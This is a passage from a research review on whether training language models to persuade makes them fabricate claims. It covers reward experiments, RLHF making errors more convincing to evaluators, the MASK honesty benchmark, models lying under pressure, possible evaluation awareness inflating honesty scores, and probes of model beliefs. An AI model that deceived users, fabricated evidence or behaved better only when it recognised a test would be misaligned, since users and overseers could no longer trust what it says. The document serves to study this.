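| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
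| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The abstract gives relative increases, which look much larger. It pairs a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, and the second figure is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Two of the other pairings mix results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation paired with it came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

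Most of the changes are also small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation that treats the 1,024 messages in each set as independent, only Qwen's rise on social media is clearly too large to be chance. The next most reliable change is Llama's fall on social media with text feedback. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and report how much the results varied, but this measures how consistent the checker is, not how much the results would change with new messages or a new training run.

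In two cases, success and falsehood did not rise together. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales increased by about half, from roughly nine pitches to 15, but its sales barely rose. Llama's posts became more popular but contained fewer unsupported figures. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and misconduct in eight of ten combinations of model and measure, but each correlation rests on no more than three points because they compared only two trained versions and one untrained version.

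The gain in sales carried over to human participants, who preferred pitches by the Llama trained with text feedback over those by the untrained version in 56.2% of 925 choices. Misrepresentation can't explain much of that preference, because GPT-4o found none in about 97% of the trained model's pitches.

### A change of audience

El and Zou repeated their experiments with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in success were similar or larger, but most of the rise in disinformation disappeared. Llama's election speeches won by 5.5 and 7.1 points under the two training methods, while the share flagged for disinformation rose only from 4.9% to 5.0%. Averaged over both models and methods, election disinformation did not change. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three runs.

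Misrepresentation in sales still increased by 18% on average, though much of that came from one run. Populist language in speeches increased with both audiences, but a phrase such as "the system is broken" can't be fact-checked.

The reward did not depend on truth for either audience, so the goals conflicted equally in both cases. This conflict reduced accuracy only where the audience preferred messages that contained unsupported claims. El and Zou suggest, but have not tested, that such claims may appeal to a worldview or life experience, which the biographies included but the demographic profiles did not.

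El and Zou acknowledge that people might also punish made-up claims more than simulated characters do, because people can draw on outside knowledge. Language models may be poor stand-ins here. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*, and a simulated customer that gives up correct beliefs easily would do little to discourage a false pitch. Their finding is about the listener, though, and doesn't establish whether a persuader's own claims become less accurate with training.

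### What counted as false

For elections and social media, GPT-4o checked for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source text. This test is clear but narrow. It would flag a correct figure the model being tested had learned in pretraining, and miss a false statement with no number in it.

In one published example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The version with rejection fine-tuning gave 78, the version with text feedback gave 80, and the untrained model avoided the error by giving no figure. Part of Qwen's rise could therefore come from including more figures, as in the British study, where replies with more claims tended to contain a larger share of false ones. El and Zou don't report how many figures the messages contained.

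The question about sales asked whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive business conduct, which is different from asking whether the pitch matches the product description. In the published example, text feedback led the model to describe a case for a Garmin watch as soft, flexible silicone, a material the listing never mentioned. A model trained on many listings for watch cases could easily guess silicone, and the guess might be right. If that is what happened, the claim came from the model's training text, and the reward only made the model more likely to state it.

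Human reviewers checked GPT-4o's answers to these questions on 20 messages for each measure and mostly agreed with them (F1 scores of about 0.9 for misrepresentation and disinformation), but the questions themselves are still narrow.

### Approval from human judges

The worry that training for approval would reward convincing mistakes is older than these experiments. Such training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts people's judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot errors.

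The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests of their own. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

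| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more often correct than before. In the first row, evaluators went from being right more than half the time to being right less than half the time. They put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes both times, and when evaluating programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

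RLHF made the models' errors more convincing, which is different from making them more frequent. The question-answering model already fabricated evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or supported the other answer. After RLHF, its fabrications were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators thought of. The percentage of accurate answers might not have shown these changes, because it counts a clumsy falsehood and a convincing one the same.

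Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correct outputs. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading questions, this was partly because the new reward did not improve the explanations, which left many evaluators unsure. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the misleading arguments came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

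The models were small and the time limits short, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Wei and colleagues cite two later studies that found related effects. In Williams and colleagues (2025), training on human feedback made models more deceptive, and in Hu and colleagues (2026), dishonesty spread to subjects unrelated to the training. Liang and colleagues' finding about a model trained to satisfy users also suggests that the reward is a more likely cause than errors in what the model had learned.

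### The new text that comes with a reward

Reward training gives the model new text to learn from, and that text may contain false or exaggerated claims. So changes during reward training don't necessarily come from the goal, even though the pretraining text stays the same.

The problem is most obvious when the new training text comes from a different source. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and measured how much the arguments it wrote after each stage changed people's views on ten political issues. Of the 835 Americans who took part, 515 read the model's arguments, and the others read neutral text or arguments by GPT-4. The first stage used web pages promoting conspiracy theories, to stop the model refusing requests to be persuasive. The second used persuasive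 arguments, and the third used pairs of more and less persuasive ones. The second stage increased attitude change by 73% over the first, and the third added almost nothing.

Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure truthfulness at any stage, and they chose their training settings with an AI judge instructed to ignore it and look only for coherent text. If the arguments turned out to be full of errors, the cause would be unclear. In the first stage, the system prompt told the model to be "helpful, truthful and honest", but the reply it had to imitate was a conspiracy page. A model could learn from this that truthful answers look like such pages. Training text can have effects this broad. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples became deceptive in other areas.

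In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote the new text itself, which makes the objection weaker but doesn't remove it. Let f be the share of the untrained model's posts that contain an unsupported figure. Let q be the chance that the audience chooses the post with such a figure when only one of the two has it. If the two posts are independent, the share among the winners is

f² + 2f(1 − f)q.

When q = 0.5, this equals f, so choosing winners adds no falsehoods unless the audience favours the unsupported figures or something that comes with them. In that case, the new examples are worse than the old ones only because of the reward. The goal conflict affects the model through these examples, so counting them as a separate cause would be a mistake.

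The formula also limits the share of winning posts with an unsupported figure to less than 2f, even if the audience always chose the post with such a figure (q = 1). For Qwen on social media, f was about 1.7%, so at most 3.3% of its training examples should have had one. After training, the rates were 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. The first could exceed the limit by chance, but the second is harder to explain that way. Qwen seems to have learned something more general than the mix of claims in the winning posts. It may have learned to include striking numbers, or the retraining may have made it less likely to follow the instruction to stay faithful. Text feedback also trained it on comments written by another model, GPT-4o-mini.

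Two more training runs would help to separate these possibilities, but El and Zou report neither. The first would train the model on a randomly chosen post from each pair. The model would train on the same amount of its own writing, but the audience would have no influence on which posts were used, so any rise in unsupported claims would have to come from the retraining itself. This control is necessary because of results like Qwen's in sales, where misrepresentation increased but success did not. The second run would remove every winning post with an unsupported claim before training. If the trained model still made more unsupported claims, it could not be copying them from its examples.

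Other designs deal with the objection more fully. When the British researchers let a reward model choose among replies without retraining the chatbot, the chatbot had no new text to learn from, and accuracy still fell slightly. Wen and colleagues' control kept the starting model and the questions the same and changed only the reward. Adding a penalty for misconduct in the courtroom game also changed only the reward. In both comparisons, the models learned from different outputs only because the rewards favoured different ones.

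In the courtroom game, Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 trials and tested on 100 others, so a prosecutor that invents a confession in a test trial can't be repeating a false fact about that trial from its training examples. It could have learned a general habit of inventing confessions from those examples, but the model wrote them itself, and training reinforced them because they swayed the juror.

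## Comparing what models say with what they believe

Changing a model's reward can show that the goal causes false claims, but outsiders can't retrain most commercial chatbots. They can, however, ask a chatbot neutrally about a false claim it made while trying to persuade. If it repeats the claim, that suggests it learned a falsehood, while rejecting the claim suggests that the cause was the goal or imitation of careless campaigners. If the neutral answer changes from one try to the next, the model may have guessed.

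### Pressure and neutral questions

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. For each example, a human contributor wrote a pressure prompt describing a situation in which honesty would conflict with another aim, such as when the model has to write a press statement.

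The model receives the pressure prompt once. Separately, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions, and those answers must be consistent with its answer to the neutral question. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the example of asking whether there are living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. A second model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them. A phrase such as "some people say" does not count as a commitment.

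The honesty score compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. Suppose the pressure prompt for the poverty example asks for a press release praising a welfare programme. The scoring would work like this:

| Neutral answers | Press release | Honesty | Accuracy of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
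| 10.5% each time (the 2019 rate) | 10.5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 10.5% each time | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| 11.4% each time | "Low", with no figure | Evasive | Accurate |
| 9%, 11%, 13% | 4% | No belief, so no lie | No belief |

A fact-checker would mark down both press releases in the first two rows, but only the first row suggests that the goal caused the problem. The third press release is a lie by this definition even though its figure is correct. In the last row, the model fabricated a figure without contradicting any belief, so MASK does not count it as a lie. The honesty score can therefore miss the kind of fabrication that the British information prompt may have encouraged.

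### How often models contradicted themselves

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was openly honest in more than 46%, and the remaining replies were evasive or came from models with no clear belief. The most capable models usually answered accurately more than 70% of the time when asked neutrally, so many of their lies were probably false statements about facts they had right, which errors in the training text can't explain.

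Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched those of the automated process in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had replied, whether it had lied, using a question designed to take it out of its role and remove the pressure. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

These rates don't show what share of a campaign chatbot's errors are lies. The contributors wrote their prompts to make existing models fail, and some prompts explicitly ask for a false position, whereas a campaign chatbot chooses its own claims. To measure that share, researchers could turn the claims that a fact-checker had marked false into neutral questions and ask the same model. They should mix in true claims to catch a model that tends to answer "no".

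They would also have to correct for mistakes in the test. Let d be the share of false claims that the model really does take to be false. Suppose the test flags a fraction a of those claims, and wrongly flags a fraction b of the others. The share it flags is then

f = ad + b(1 − d), so d = (f − b)/(a − b).

With a = 0.86 and b = 0.14, which would be roughly in line with the hand-labelled check, a test that flagged 30% of the false claims would imply that the model recognised only 22% of them as false. If the test flagged 14%, the model might not have recognised any.

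### Larger models and newer ones

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the fall, because smaller models fail the consistency check more often, and a model with no belief can't be scored as lying. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the honesty score. In an online post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of the score give weaker correlations, and that they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

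The larger models in the British study were more accurate while persuading, but this is compatible with the MASK result. When a chatbot can choose its claims, having learned more facts helps it choose true ones. A MASK prompt pushes the model towards a particular falsehood, so having learned the right answer helps only if the model still gives it.

Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives 2026 MASK honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. CCStartup (2026) reported an honesty rate of 92% for Opus 4.7, apparently on the same benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% in the original test. Given the earlier results, post-training is a more likely reason for the gain than model size.

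The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to say something it knows is untrue, it complies more often than they do if it expects little harm. A model might well consider a campaign exaggeration harmless enough.

Models may also score highly partly because they recognise the test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made. The audit transcripts did not come from MASK prompts, and Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. But a model that recognises an honesty test could be more honest there than in a real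 campaign.

### Lying and indifference to truth

A model that contradicts its own neutral answer isn't necessarily lying in the ordinary sense. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect.

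Indifference is therefore a third possibility, besides error and deceit. An indifferent speaker has λ = 0 in the formula v + λc, so it chooses claims only for their persuasive value, and some of them happen to be true. Its beliefs may be accurate, and unlike someone trying to plant a false belief, it doesn't choose claims because they are false. The goal-conflict explanation requires only indifference.

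Liang and colleagues measure indifference with what they call the Bullshit Index. For each statement, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to the answer "true" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model claims in its actual reply that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

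Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements the model claims are true and false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim. In this invented example, three speakers have the same beliefs about four statements:

| Statement | Belief p | Sincere speaker | Consistent liar | Indifferent speaker |
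|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 2 | 0.9 | True | False | False |
| 3 | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| 4 | 0.1 | False | True | False |
| Correlation r | | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Index | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The liar scores zero because its claims depend on its beliefs as closely as the sincere speaker's do, only in reverse. But real liars rarely lie about every statement. A speaker who is sincere about statements 1, 2 and 4 and lies about 3 has a correlation of 0.58 and an index of 0.42, even if the lie was fully deliberate. A middling score could therefore come from either occasional lying or partial indifference.

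To see what training on human feedback does, Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The prompt told the assistant whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, or left this unknown. They compared a model before and after training to satisfy users. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

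| Information in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The prompt supplied the facts, as in the courtroom game, so false beliefs from pretraining are an unlikely cause. Before training, the model was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when it did not. After training, the difference was 30 points, so the facts still had some influence on what the model said.

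When it was unknown whether the product had the feature, the model had no fact to lie about, yet it usually claimed that the product had the feature. This resembles the bluffing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to tests that reward guessing. Anthropic found a milder case in Claude Opus 5, which surprisingly often gave confident answers when it was unsure.

The training also made true but misleading statements more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their choices. The loss from true but selective statements grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. MASK would not detect this change because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

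A prompt can have similar effects without any training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims increased by 26.1% in GPT-4o mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are less certain than those in the table because an AI judge decided what counted as misleading language, and people asked to do the same agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

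### Reading belief from internal activity

A model's answer to a neutral question is still something it says, and it could be false too. Some researchers therefore use probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations to distinguish true statements from false ones.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes on models playing historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, might say that light travels through an "aether", as many scientists of his time thought. The probes gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a false one 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B.

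Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on which statements the probe scored as true. Training on 300 examples of the character's speech had much the same result. In Llama, the character's false beliefs moved up by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs only 14.2% of the time, and it often retracted them while staying in character.

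Other training had larger effects. Training models on bad medical advice can make them broadly malicious. In Llama, this training raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues did not study persuasion, but the results suggest that prompting a model to persuade may leave its beliefs mostly intact, while training it to persuade may change them. The courtroom models increasingly failed to recognise their own fabrications, which is consistent with training changing their beliefs.

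Probes can be unreliable in this kind of setting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes and a new one on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. In the second, true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. A third test used arithmetic questions in which only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction.

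The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe always ranked true answers above false ones, 0.5 means it did no better than chance, and 0 means it always ranked false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Wrong answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
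| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Many of the older probes had apparently learned to detect obedience as well as truth. This is a serious problem for studying persuasion, because a model that invents a statistic after being told to persuade may be following its instructions, and such a probe could classify the invention as honest. The new probe avoided this problem because it was trained on examples in which the true answer went against the instruction. It scored at least 0.900 in all three models, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain.

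*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to track the beliefs of a model being persuaded during a conversation. After each turn, the method copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question to the copy and reads the model's probabilities for the two answers. It then discards the copy so that the question can't influence the rest of the conversation. The same method could be applied to the persuading model to show whether its confidence in a claim was low when it made the claim or changed afterwards.

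### Whether there is a belief to find

One objection to all these methods is that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Repeating a question, as in MASK, shows whether the answer is stable, and the related questions test whether it stays consistent when the wording changes. Larger models pass these checks more often, which suggests that their answers reflect something more settled than a reaction to one phrase. Thin training text is most likely to cause errors in the unstable cases, so a study of persuasion should report them separately rather than discard them.

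Playing a role may also change what a model reports. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might sincerely report the character's beliefs, and it is debatable whether the model is then lying. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this question by comparing the model's claims with its "default belief", the answer the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They use this definition for safety reasons, since a false claim can harm a user whether or not the model was playing a role.

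The default belief is also the right comparison for deciding between the training-data and conflicting-goals explanations. Researchers can test whether the same model would make the claim if it had no persuasive goal, and they don't have to decide what the role believes. Reward training can change the default belief itself, so the comparison has to use the model from before that training.

The hardest objection is that a model may have no settled belief until someone asks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this argument about a guessing game in which a model is supposed to keep a secret in mind. Asking the model later shows only what it favours at that point, and it may not have settled on a secret before then. Similarly, a chatbot that rejects its own statistic after a conversation may not have represented it as false while writing it.

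Asking the model a neutral question both before and after the conversation would give better evidence, as would changing the internal activity that a probe reads and checking whether the model's claims also change. Even without such evidence, a model that consistently answers the neutral question correctly can produce the right information when it isn't trying to persuade. This rules out simple ignorance but doesn't show that the false claim was a lie.
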